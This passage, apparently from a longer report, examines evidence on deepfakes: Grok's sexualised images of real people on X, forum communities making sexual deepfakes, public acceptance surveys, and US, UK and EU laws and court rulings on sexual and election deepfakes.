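The 22.7% figure for private individuals is much less reliable than the figure for gender, because the model identified people's public role correctly only 52% of the time. It couldn't look anyone up, and even human coders struggled to tell a private person from a minor content creator. The Delft researchers call their estimate conservative, since some people in other categories may really have been private individuals. But the model may also have classed someone with 50,000 followers as a private individual. The estimate shows that many targets weren't famous, but it isn't precise enough to put the share of private individuals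 between, say, 20% and 25%.

### Comparing 3% with millions

"Millions of images" and "3% of conversations" measure different things, though the first sounds much worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated a total for the platform, while the Delft researchers estimated a share of the public conversations in which Grok made an image. To turn that share into a total, they would need to know how many such conversations there were.

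| Source | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Weeks after the December 2025 launch | All sexualised images of real people that Grok made on X | Millions |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 19 February–27 March 2026 | Share of public conversations with a Grok image | 2.94–3.05% |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | The same | Share of all sampled public Grok conversations | 0.07% |

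The last row divides the same 1,526 cases by all two million conversations instead of the 50,041 with images. A defender of X could quote 0.07% while a critic quotes "millions", and both figures could be accurate.

The periods also differ. All the Delft data comes from after January, when X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and announced technical limits on sexualised edits of real people. At a rate of 3%, Grok would need about 67 million image conversations to produce two million sexual deepfakes, assuming one per conversation. This suggests that the rate may have been higher in the first weeks, that people were using the tool very heavily, or both. The Delft researchers found that Grok was still making such images every day, but they can't say whether the restrictions worked because they have no earlier data.

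### What forums add

Grok made sexual deepfakes easy to request, but people were already making them in large numbers elsewhere. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a long-running series of threads on the anonymous forum 4chan and six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. They collected 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit between 9 June and 21 November 2025.

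The 4chan threads received about 1,700 comments a day, and 119,418 of the comments contained an image or video. The researchers chose not to view the files, so this figure is not a count of sexual deepfakes. The files could include ordinary photographs, jokes and several versions of the same picture. The Reddit total is an even poorer measure of sexual deepfakes, because many of the posts concern fictional characters.

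Other numbers better show how organised this activity is. On 4chan, users shared 156 files that adapt an image generator to a particular person, covering 141 celebrities, all women. On Reddit, they posted links to 54 commercial nudify apps. Experienced members also taught beginners, and Medeiros and colleagues linked these teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer went on to make sexual deepfakes.

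Celebrities are prominent on these forums partly because strangers recognise them, so the forums are a poor guide to how often private people are targets. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of students using nudify tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, and these figures cover only incidents that became public.

### What never gets recorded

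The Delft researchers could not see private conversations with Grok, where a user who fears exposure would be more likely to ask for a sexual image. Deleted posts are a smaller gap in the data. The 1,436 conversations with missing images may well have included abusive images more often than the rest, since users and moderators have good reason to remove them. Even if every one had contained a sexual deepfake, the overall rate would be 5.8%.

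Political records also have gaps. Advertising totals leave out unpaid posts, such as the picture of a female version of Talarico that the governor of Texas posted in June. They also leave out private messages. In India, a market trader told NPR that friends had forwarded him AI-generated memes on WhatsApp, where researchers can't count them.

None of these records can show how a deepfake affected the people who saw it. A view count doesn't measure how many viewers believed the video, laughed at it or scrolled past after a second. The Delft study didn't track what happened to an image after Grok posted it, or whether the person in it found out.

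The lack of data on private messages matters more for sexual deepfakes than for political ones. A fake video has to reach many voters to change an election, and by then a journalist or an opponent will probably have noticed it. A sexual deepfake can do serious harm in one workplace WhatsApp group, as some of the Australian perpetrators' accounts suggest, and researchers are unlikely to count it.

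## Focus groups and other studies on acceptance of generative video

Many people who fear deepfakes still accept some uses of the technology. They are more tolerant of people making synthetic videos of themselves than of videos of politicians, celebrities or friends. But acceptance is low even for the more popular uses. Most studies measured fear and acceptance at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the resistance comes from fear.

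### Three conversations in Boston

In 2023, Denia and Durant held three one-hour conversations about deepfakes to find out whether people who are closer to a technology like it more. They compared the familiar view that "to know science is to love it" with the argument by the sociologists Collins and Pinch that "distance lends enchantment", because science looks simpler from far away.

The 12 people in the first conversation had just finished "Make a Fake", a three-session evening class at the MIT Museum on making and detecting simple deepfakes. They talked mostly about what they could do with the technology. One was building a portfolio and planned to have a deepfake "clone" narrate it, to avoid putting on make-up and setting up lights. A teacher imagined a deepfake of the school's principal praising a rival school, "with his permission, of course". They discussed misuse calmly and worried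 more about keeping up with new developments.

Nearly all of the 14 museum visitors in the second conversation had a background in science or technology. About half weighed good and bad points, while the rest focused on the bad ones, especially how society was adopting AI. One participant worried that relatives and college friends couldn't think about AI the way museum visitors could. The same person's favourite social media video was a deepfake of Joe Biden and Donald Trump discussing hardcore punk.

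The third group, 13 people recruited near a shopping mall and the public library, was the most negative, with only two purely positive participants. One participant described scammers who had copied a client's voice from social media videos, and another believed that some online doctors were deepfakes. Participants compared AI to the disasters in *Jurassic Park* and *I, Robot*.

Denia and Durant also identified each group's frame, the perspective that shapes what people think matters about a subject.

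| Group | Overall attitude | Whom they mostly talked about | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had taken the class | Positive | Themselves | "Social Progress": technology improves life |
| Museum visitors | Mixed | Other people, who know less | "Deficit Model": public ignorance is the problem |
| Passers-by | Negative | The people who make and control AI | "Pandora's Box": technology escapes control |

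### Whether familiarity brings acceptance

People who sign up for an evening class on making deepfakes probably like the technology already, and many of these students had professional reasons to learn it. Denia and Durant didn't compare the students' attitudes before and after the class, so we can't tell whether learning to make deepfakes made them like the technology more. The researchers also offered the students a full refund for taking part and held the conversation straight after the last session, when it may have felt rude to be very critical.

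Another problem is that the news alone could have made the later groups more negative. The students met on 27 February, the museum visitors on 24 April and the passers-by on 27 May. In those three months, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and Congress held its first hearing on AI oversight. There was also only one group of each kind, so a few talkative people could have skewed the results.

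A lottery would give a fairer test. The museum could invite applications for the class, admit half the applicants at random, and ask all of them about deepfakes beforehand and again a few months later. Since all of them would have wanted to take the class, the museum could attribute a difference between the two halves to the class.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity helps people see benefits without making them less afraid. Yang (2026), in *Deepfakes by another name … are still dangerous*, surveyed 406 people in the United States with an average age of about 21. Those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI saw somewhat more benefit but no less risk. Yan, Morrow and colleagues found no detectable relationship between using AI tools and worrying about election misinformation. The Boston students fit this pattern, since they had plans for the technology and still brought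 up its misuse.

### What people hear about deepfakes

Denia and Durant think people with little experience of a technology rely more on images from the news and films. American media portrayed AI very negatively in early 2023, so the people with the least experience of it were negative too. If they are right, people with little experience of a technology should like it when its public image is good, and they suggest looking for a test case in a field such as black hole research. They also caution against treating the students as more rational than the passers-by, because the students' optimism may have come from narrow personal and professional interests.

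People who follow Swiss news may hear little about harmless uses of deepfakes. Vogler and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Deepfakes*, analysed all 380 articles that mentioned deepfakes on eleven Swiss news sites from December 2017 to the end of 2023. About 60% were negative and 7% positive. Entertainment was the only subject with much favourable coverage. The tone was positive in 34.8% of the articles on film, music or gaming, or about 23 of the roughly 27 positive articles overall.

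Entertainment's share of the coverage fell from 23.4% in 2017–2022 to 8.1% in 2023, as deepfakes became bigger news. In 2023, the eleven sites together published about 12 articles on entertainment, compared with about 60 on disinformation. The share of negative articles rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

Vogler and Rauchfleisch also used a survey of 1,359 people in Switzerland from September 2023. Frequent news users were more likely to have heard of deepfakes and to think they influenced public opinion. People who spent more time on video platforms were more likely to have seen one. This fits Denia and Durant's distinction between experience and media images, although the survey can't show that news coverage caused anyone's opinion. People with high trust in the media thought deepfakes had less influence, which doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that alarming news makes its audience afraid.

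In Verma's *One Video Could Start a War*, 33 American adults discussed the technology's impact on society. The main themes were all harms, including political misinformation, polarisation and the deception of children. Some of the participants may still have enjoyed face-swap videos as much as the museum visitor who liked the one about punk. A person can think a technology is bad for society and still want to use it, or at least to watch what others make with it.

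### Changing the word

The origins of the word "deepfake", and the "fake" in it, may make it more frightening to people than a neutral term. To test this, Yang questioned about half of the participants on "deepfakes" and the rest on "synthetic avatars". The participants were 211 business school students and 195 people from an online panel, and the main analysis covered 401 of them.

Participants rated the risk of "deepfakes" at an average of 3.83 on a five-point scale and that of "synthetic avatars" at 3.35, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The choice of name made no clear difference to how much benefit they saw or how acceptable they found particular uses. They saw very little benefit under either name, about 1.5 out of 5 on average.

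These results are the closest available to an experiment on whether fear reduces acceptance. The new name lowered perceived risk by 0.48 points, but acceptance rose by only about 0.05 points (calculated from the published group averages). Given the sample size, the true change was probably between a fall of 0.08 and a rise of 0.18. If the name affected acceptance only by making people less afraid, reducing perceived risk by one point would raise acceptance by only about 0.1 points (0.05 ÷ 0.48).

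There are good reasons not to rely on that number. "Synthetic avatar" may suggest something different from a deepfake, not just sound gentler, since many people would picture a cartoonish figure that represents its own user. Someone who strongly objects to a use can also become a little less hostile and still choose the lowest answer on the scale. One of the four statements in the risk score was that the technology should be banned, so the score partly measures acceptance. Lower scores under the new name could mean that fewer people wanted a ban, even though they were no happier with any of the uses in the questionnaire.

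Wack and colleagues found that the terms people use for synthetic content can affect how they see its benefits as well as its risks. Yang found no effect on perceived benefit, but the participants were young and many were students at one business school, so that result may not apply to the general public.

Platforms choosing a label also need to know whether users understand it. MIT Sloan describes a survey of more than 5,100 people in five countries that tested which terms people understood correctly. Researchers assigned each person one of nine terms, including "deepfake", "synthetic" and "AI generated", and then described 20 types of content. A term that people understand may still put them off, and a pleasant one such as "synthetic avatar" could leave them unaware that a video shows something that never happened.

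### Perceived risk and support for restrictions

Another way to study acceptance is to test whether people who see more danger in deepfakes are more willing to restrict them. *Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) tested this with 1,361 people in Switzerland, apparently using the same September 2023 survey as Vogler and Rauchfleisch. It measured perceived risk to politics, journalism, the economy and the respondent personally, and estimated how each related to support for restrictions, holding the others constant.

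Perceived risk to journalism had the strongest relationship with support for restrictions. People who rated that risk one standard deviation higher supported restrictions 0.27 standard deviations more. The figure was 0.25 for perceived risk to the economy and only 0.08 for personal risk. It was about zero for political risk, although people rated that risk higher than the personal one.

In the analysis, people who see more risk to politics don't want more regulation than others who see the same risk to journalism, the economy and themselves. This doesn't mean that people who fear political deepfakes don't want restrictions. Someone who thinks deepfakes threaten democracy probably thinks they threaten journalism too, so the figure for journalism may already include most of the effect of political fear. Vogler and colleagues suggest instead that people regard regulation as a job for politicians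 and may doubt that the state can deal with political deepfakes.

The measure of support is also too broad to show whether people reject the technology or only some of its uses. It averages answers to four questions about a general ban, legal rules for prohibiting deepfakes, state regulation and self-regulation by platforms. A person who wants every deepfake banned and a film fan who wants strict rules against fraud would both score high.

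None of the four risks dealt specifically with sexual deepfakes. In an unplanned analysis, Vogler and colleagues found the strongest support for restrictions among women who thought deepfakes influenced both their own opinions and other people's. They suggest that these women may have had sexual deepfakes in mind. That is possible, but the question was about influence on opinions, and women who saw little influence on anyone also supported restrictions fairly strongly.

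### Whose likeness, and for what purpose

Yang's survey compares uses more directly. The table shows the share of participants who agreed that each use was acceptable, with the two wordings combined.

| Use | Agreed it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| For yourself | 16.0% |
| To enhance beauty | 5.7% |
| Of friends or family | 4.0% |
| Of celebrities | 4.0% |
| Of politicians | 2.5% |
| For pornography | 1.2% |

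Consent probably explains part of this ranking, because people who make a video of themselves have agreed to appear in it. The other questions seem not to have specified whether the people shown had agreed. A participant who rejected videos of friends may have imagined making them secretly, and might have answered differently about a birthday video that everyone had agreed to. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*, 84% wanted protection from unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and appearance, but people can want that and still enjoy authorised copies.

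Fewer than one in six participants supported even the most widely accepted use, and 52% agreed that the technology should be banned. Only 8.2% thought it had beneficial applications. The participants were about 21 years old, so their answers don't fit the idea that growing up online makes young people relaxed about synthetic media.

The question about politicians covers very different kinds of video. Wack and colleagues describe realistic deepfakes from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York that showed him doing various jobs around the city. Cuomo had presumably agreed to appear in them, but viewers could still have been misled. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published an obviously unrealistic deepfake mocking Trump's ballroom renovation. Trump probably didn't agree to it, but few viewers would have thought it was real. A label or an absurd scene can keep viewers from being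 misled, but it doesn't protect the person shown, which requires consent.

In 2023, the Swiss politician Andreas Glarner published a deepfake in which Sibel Arslan, a Green member of parliament, seemed to demand the deportation of criminal foreigners, the opposite of her real position. Vogler and Rauchfleisch report that people soon recognised it as fake because it was implausible and badly made. Glarner called it a joke, but a more plausible and better-made version would have been harder to tell from an attempt to deceive voters.

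Dead people can't give consent, but some may need less protection than others. One of the Boston museum visitors liked the idea of learning history from a deepfake of George Washington. *Deepfake duality* (Azzen, 2025) compares a humanitarian deepfake, made with its subject's consent, to the use of a dead politician's likeness, which met public resistance. The two cases differ in both purpose and consent, so they can't show whether people objected to the purpose or the lack of consent. A charity appeal by a dead politician, made with the family's permission, would be a more informative comparison.

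Opinion on news is clearer, although the figures cover all AI-made news, not just video. In a 2024 survey by the University of Zurich, 6.2% of respondents were willing to pay for news made entirely by AI, and 25.2% for news made with its help. Respondents were most willing to pay for news made without AI, and they considered journalism the riskiest field for AI, ahead of the military and healthcare. This matches the finding by Vogler and colleagues that perceived risk to journalism was most strongly related to support for restrictions on deepfakes.

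There is less evidence on education, film and advertising. In the study by Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, participants found an educational video about viruses somewhat less credible when it had a synthetic face and voice, but still rated it well above the middle of the scale. Favourable news coverage suggests that journalists find film uses less threatening, but it doesn't measure what audiences think. None of these studies asked people to judge a film, a lesson and an advertisement that used the same person's likeness, so any ranking of the three would be a guess.

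### What people do

Few people had made a deepfake by the middle of the decade. Sippy and colleagues found that 8% of UK adults had done so by June 2024. Their question covered swapping faces in a photo or video and generating or editing audio from a voice sample, whether for fun or for any other purpose. Crest's 2025 survey found a similarly low share.

Sippy and colleagues report in their subtitle that 8% create deepfakes and 90% are concerned about them. These figures alone don't show that people use the technology despite fearing it, because the 8% could all be among the 10% who are not concerned, or they could all be worried. To find out, researchers would need to report concern separately for people who had made a deepfake and people who hadn't.

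Low use doesn't prove that fear is keeping people away, either. Someone may never have made a deepfake because they have no reason to, don't know which app to use or would rather watch other people's. Watching is more common, and 50.2% of people in the same survey had seen deepfakes of entertainers and other celebrities, though some would have come across them by chance.

Knowing that a video is synthetic may not put viewers off much. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested different label designs on social media posts. The labels made people more likely to believe that content was AI-made but didn't significantly change whether they liked, commented on or shared it. Engagement did differ between political and entertainment content. The result suggests that people who tell a pollster they dislike AI content may treat it much like anything else in their feed, although a "like" is a weak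 sign of approval and people sometimes share a video to complain about it.

The UK surveys are a poor guide to how the public received Sora and Veo, the video generators from OpenAI and Google, in 2025 and 2026. Sippy and colleagues collected their answers in 2024, and their question about making deepfakes would miss someone who had only generated a video of a dragon from a text description. That person could still be horrified by a fake video of a neighbour. Download figures would show how many people had tried such a tool, but not whether they had been afraid of it or what they were willing to make.

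Usage records offer limited evidence on that last question. The small share of sexual deepfakes in the Delft study suggests that most people were using Grok's image tool for something else, even after the scandal over its sexual images. But these people had chosen to use Grok in public, so they don't represent anyone the scandal had put off. Acceptance isn't always reassuring, since Crest found that people who felt positive about AI were more likely to tolerate sexual deepfakes.

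### How to isolate the effect of fear

None of these studies isolates the effect of fear on acceptance. Surveys can't show whether fear makes people reject synthetic video or whether people who already dislike it are quicker to call it dangerous. Yang's experiment changed perceived risk by randomly varying a name, but the name may also have changed what people pictured.

A better experiment would vary people's fear while using the same name for the videos throughout. Researchers could randomly assign people to read real news reports about political deepfakes, sexual deepfakes or an equally alarming subject unrelated to AI, such as contaminated food, and check that the reports had changed people's fear. A few days later, in what looked like a separate survey, everyone would judge short descriptions of synthetic videos. The descriptions would vary at random in whose likeness the video used,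 whether that person had agreed, whether the video was labeled and what it was for.

A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/d² people, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 altogether, whereas Yang had about 200 for each name.

Participants should also make a real choice, such as whether to watch a labelled AI-made film or an ordinary one, or whether to try a video generator for free. If fear makes people reject the technology as a whole, those who had read about deepfakes would avoid even the labelled film whose actors had all agreed to appear. If fear makes them reject only harmful uses, they would judge secret or deceptive videos more harshly but watch the film as often as everyone else.

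## Laws and platform rules made in response

In the United States, a federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes has been in force since May 2025, but federal judges have struck down or partly blocked state laws on election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana. Public opinion doesn't explain the difference. Large majorities want action against deepfakes, but the pollsters behind the main surveys don't ask which kind people have in mind.

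### What people want

In an August 2025 survey designed by Boston University, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans whether social media platforms should have to remove "unauthorized deepfakes just as they would pull down copyrighted music". Half of respondents strongly agreed, another 31% agreed and 5% disagreed. Support was 80% among Republicans and 87% among Democrats.

The survey question's wording made it easy to agree. "Unauthorized" suggests that somebody has broken a rule, and the comparison with music makes removal sound routine. But a parody of a president is also unauthorized, and people might have answered differently if the question had mentioned one. All five statements in the survey proposed some kind of protection, and none mentioned users whose lawful posts a platform might remove by mistake.

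Somewhat fewer people (75%) supported a right to license their voice and likeness for AI training. Susanna Lee, who worked on the survey, thinks people are more comfortable with protection from harm than with ownership rights.

In Britain, a YouGov poll for Full Fact (2026) found in March that 66% of adults thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, while 9% thought it was doing the right amount. Full Fact campaigns for new rules, and respondents give up nothing by answering "too little". The question also did not cover sexual deepfakes, which do much of their harm without misinforming anyone.

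### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread from 4chan to X, where one post reportedly had more than 47 million views before it was removed. X blocked searches for her name for two days. Microsoft changed its image generator, Designer, which people suspected had produced the images. The White House press secretary called the images "alarming" and said platforms had a duty to act. By the end of the month, senators from both parties had introduced a bill to let victims sue.

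That bill, the DEFIANCE Act, did not become law in 2024. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists it among several failed attempts in Congress, including one from 2023, and notes that 48 states had some kind of law on image-based sexual abuse before the Swift images appeared.

Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Senator Ted Cruz first introduced in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Cruz said the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, had inspired it. A classmate had circulated fake nudes of her in 2023. The Taylor Swift deepfakes drew wide attention to the problem and may have helped the bill, but President Trump signed it 16 months after they spread, so they were hardly the only cause.

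In early February 2024, EU negotiators agreed on a directive that requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by mid-2027. The European Commission had proposed the directive in March 2022, nearly two years before the Swift images spread, although the timing of the agreement made it look like a quick response to them.

### The Grok scandal

The fastest responses to Grok needed no new law. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January 2026, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so within the week. All three had restored access by 1 February, Malaysia and the Philippines after X or xAI promised new safeguards. But the Delft researchers found that Grok was still making sexual deepfakes every day in late February and March.

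In Britain, the scandal changed the timing of a law more than its content. In 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create sexual deepfakes, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. On 12 January 2026, three days after Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he might consider banning X, the government announced that it would bring the offence into force. Ofcom opened an investigation into X the same day.

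French prosecutors had also been investigating X before the scandal. They started with complaints about its algorithms and data extraction, later added sexual deepfakes to the investigation, and searched the company's Paris offices in February.

The European Commission responded more directly. As *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes, the Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and cited the risks of building Grok into X.

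Minnesota officials also said their ban on nudify tools was meant to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products such as Grok Imagine, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But the bill had been before the legislature since 2025, months before X users began asking Grok to undress people in large numbers, so Grok may be why the bill passed in 2026 but not why legislators wrote it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, adds that sexual images of children were already illegal and that nothing in the ban is specific to minors.

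X limited Grok's image tools to paying users. According to an audit of 43 incidents, cited in the Delft study, this made X money from the feature without addressing the risk. xAI has since begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards.

### The main rules

| Rule | What it does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images, real or fake, without consent; requires platforms to remove them on request | Ban in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
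| Offence in England and Wales | Bans making a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent | In force since early 2026 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Requires professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes | Due to apply from August 2026 |
| EU investigation of X | Examines the risks from Grok | Opened in early 2026, no outcome known |
| Minnesota's nudify ban | Bans offering tools that add realistic nudity to a picture of an identifiable person | On hold since 2 October 2026 |
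| California's AB 2655 | Required platforms to remove reported deepfakes of candidates near elections | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Restricted deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana's AI campaign law | Restricts AI ads that misrepresent a candidate's position | Blocked in September 2026 for one group and its organiser |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image without consent. According to the National Law Review, a victim who wants an image removed sends the platform a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement of their good-faith belief that it was non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency,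 enforces this duty. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation and runs a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests (FTC, 2026).

The ban covers publishing, so it does not stop a person from making a sexual deepfake and keeping it. The day after enforcement of the removal duty began, the FTC sent letters warning 12 nudify companies about having no process for removing images, not about making them. Such a process is little help if the tool sends the image privately to the person who asked for it. The FTC said in the letters that they were not formal findings of a violation.

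The law in England and Wales goes further and covers making an image, even if nobody else sees it. Sharing one has been an offence since January 2024, but some makers don't seem to have known this. Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who argued in August 2025 that AI pornography of celebrities was technically still legal in the UK.

The EU's disclosure duty is aimed more at deception. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. Makers of obviously satirical or artistic work can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the EU has also amended the AI Act to ban nudify apps, with enforcement due in December 2026.

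### Consent, satire and the courts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including much false and offensive speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible.

A law on intimate images can pass that test. In 2020, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent. According to Masnick, the court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech, but found the law narrow enough to be constitutional. It applied only to people who intentionally shared an image without consent, when they knew or should have known that the person in it expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, science and matters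 of public interest.

Basing a law against sexual deepfakes on consent makes it easier to limit. A judge has to decide only whether the person in the image agreed to it, not whether it is true, fair or funny. The law also leaves other ways to criticise someone, such as attacking a senator's voting record.

If the same consent rule applied to political satire, politicians could ban any joke they disliked by refusing consent. Legislators have therefore tried to define illegal political deepfakes by deception or harm, which are much harder to define narrowly.

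Hawaii banned distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Effective political criticism usually carries that risk. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued, and Judge Shanlyn Park ruled that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

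In Montana, the problem was deciding what counts as misrepresenting a candidate, which can be hard when an ad mixes real statements with altered ones, as Ken Paxton's did in Texas. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the political committee whose ads he coordinates feared prosecution after complaints during the primary. Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing its law against them, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. She found that the restrictions probably violate the First Amendment, but her order doesn't protect other advertisers.

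Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that X, a satire site and others challenged California's deepfake removal law under the First Amendment. The judge instead relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the ruling is less useful for judging whether such laws violate free speech.

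A law on sexual deepfakes can have the same problem if it leaves out consent. Minnesota's nudify ban applies to tools based on what they can produce, so it would seem to cover digitally creating a nude scene even when the actor has consented. Masnick argues that this makes the ban far broader than the law the state's court upheld in 2020. One reply is that a nudify tool cannot reliably check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a ban with an exception for consent might be easy to evade.

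No court has settled that argument. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the district judge refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The appeals court then suspended the ban while the case continues.

### Whether regulation has reduced sexual deepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts on three sites from November 2024 to September 2025, around the time Congress passed the Take It Down Act. The sites were 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and two large pornographic sites, which the researchers call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

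On 28 April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later, on 5 May, the best-known sexual deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers treated these as a single event because they couldn't separate the effects.

They estimated what would have happened otherwise with a synthetic control, which here is a weighted average of other pornographic subforums on the same site. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the deepfake subforum before the event. If Y is the number of posts in the deepfake subforum, X1 to Xn are the numbers in the comparison subforums and w1 to wn are their weights, the estimated effect in week t is:

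effect(t) = Y(t) − [w1X1(t) + w2X2(t) + … + wnXn(t)]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison subforum as if it had been the affected one. They measured each subforum's divergence from its control relative to how well that control had fitted beforehand. The p-value is the share of all the subforums tested whose relative divergence was at least as large as that of the subforum actually affected.

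| Subforum | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Activity rose in three of the five subforums and showed no clear change in the other two. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the test included only ten boards and so couldn't produce a p-value below 0.10. The 4chan posts are clearly relevant, though, since 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 thread-opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

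The study is good evidence that the Act and the closure did not cause a visible drop on these sites. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the increases, although the paper sometimes uses causal language. Better image generators could have increased posts in AI subforums without affecting ordinary pornography, and in the synthetic control analysis that increase would look like an effect of the Act or the closure. On Site A, posts began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British deadline for platforms on 16 March.

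Some of the increase presumably came from former MrDeepfakes users. But that site averaged about 130 posts a week (about 49,000 in roughly seven years), so its users would have had to become much more active to account for an extra 737 posts a week on Site A alone.

The data also end almost eight months before platforms had to start removing images on request, and they don't cover the later seizures of websites. In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized domains with sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more sites, which depicted 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*).

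Earlier closures suggest that some of this activity will move elsewhere. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research on two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. Two large sex advertising sites closed within weeks, but within months offshore sites were getting more advertisements and visitors.

Medeiros and colleagues recommend stricter rules for the services that sexual deepfake forums rely on, such as payment companies, model-hosting sites and file-sharing services. Losing a provider can close a site, as happened with MrDeepfakes, but sites can also find substitutes. The model-sharing site CivitAI turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment companies withdrew.

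### Too much law or too little

Fear of political deepfakes has arguably produced bad laws. Hawaii passed its political deepfake law in 2024, when many people expected deepfakes to disrupt elections. Little disruption followed, and in experiments deepfakes have mostly done no more damage than cheapfakes or false text. A law that covers only AI-generated media therefore misses much of the deception it is supposed to prevent, and it also puts satirists at risk of prosecution.

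Supporters of such laws can argue that lawmakers shouldn't wait for a deepfake to steal an election, and that a candidate can be harmed without losing. These arguments justify some protection, but not a law as broad as Hawaii's. A ban on impersonating a candidate to mislead people about when or how to vote would cover calls like those in New Hampshire without restricting most satire.

The Take It Down Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a reported picture breaks the law. The expected penalty for leaving it up is about $530 (0.01 × $53,088), assuming the FTC pursues every violation. If the platform removes the picture in good faith, the Act protects it from liability even if the picture is lawful. A careful platform will therefore delete almost anything reported, including some news photographs and consensual adult material.

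Supporters of fast removal reply that delay does more harm than a mistaken removal, because a lawful picture can go back up later but a victim can't make colleagues forget what they have seen. This is persuasive for a private person's nude image, but less so for a news photograph that matters most on the day it appears. A quick appeal for the person who posted the picture would reduce the harm from mistakes without slowing removals.

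Some critics say governments have protected people too little, and for sexual deepfakes the evidence is strong. The images began circulating in 2017, but the United States had no federal ban until 2025. Even now, the removal process starts only when a victim finds the image, which many may never do. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites they studied.

Creating more offences won't necessarily fix this, because a new law won't help much if the police only tell a victim to delete the photo, as they told one of the Australian women. The recent seizures suggest that authorities can do more when they try.

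The case for more protection against political deepfakes is weaker than the case for more protection against sexual ones. Full Fact wants the British government to add rules on political deepfakes to its elections bill, and most people in its poll wanted the government to do more about AI misinformation. But respondents weren't asked to choose between a ban, a label and better fact-checking. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament the way American judges struck down Hawaii's law, so any protection for satire would have to be in the bill.

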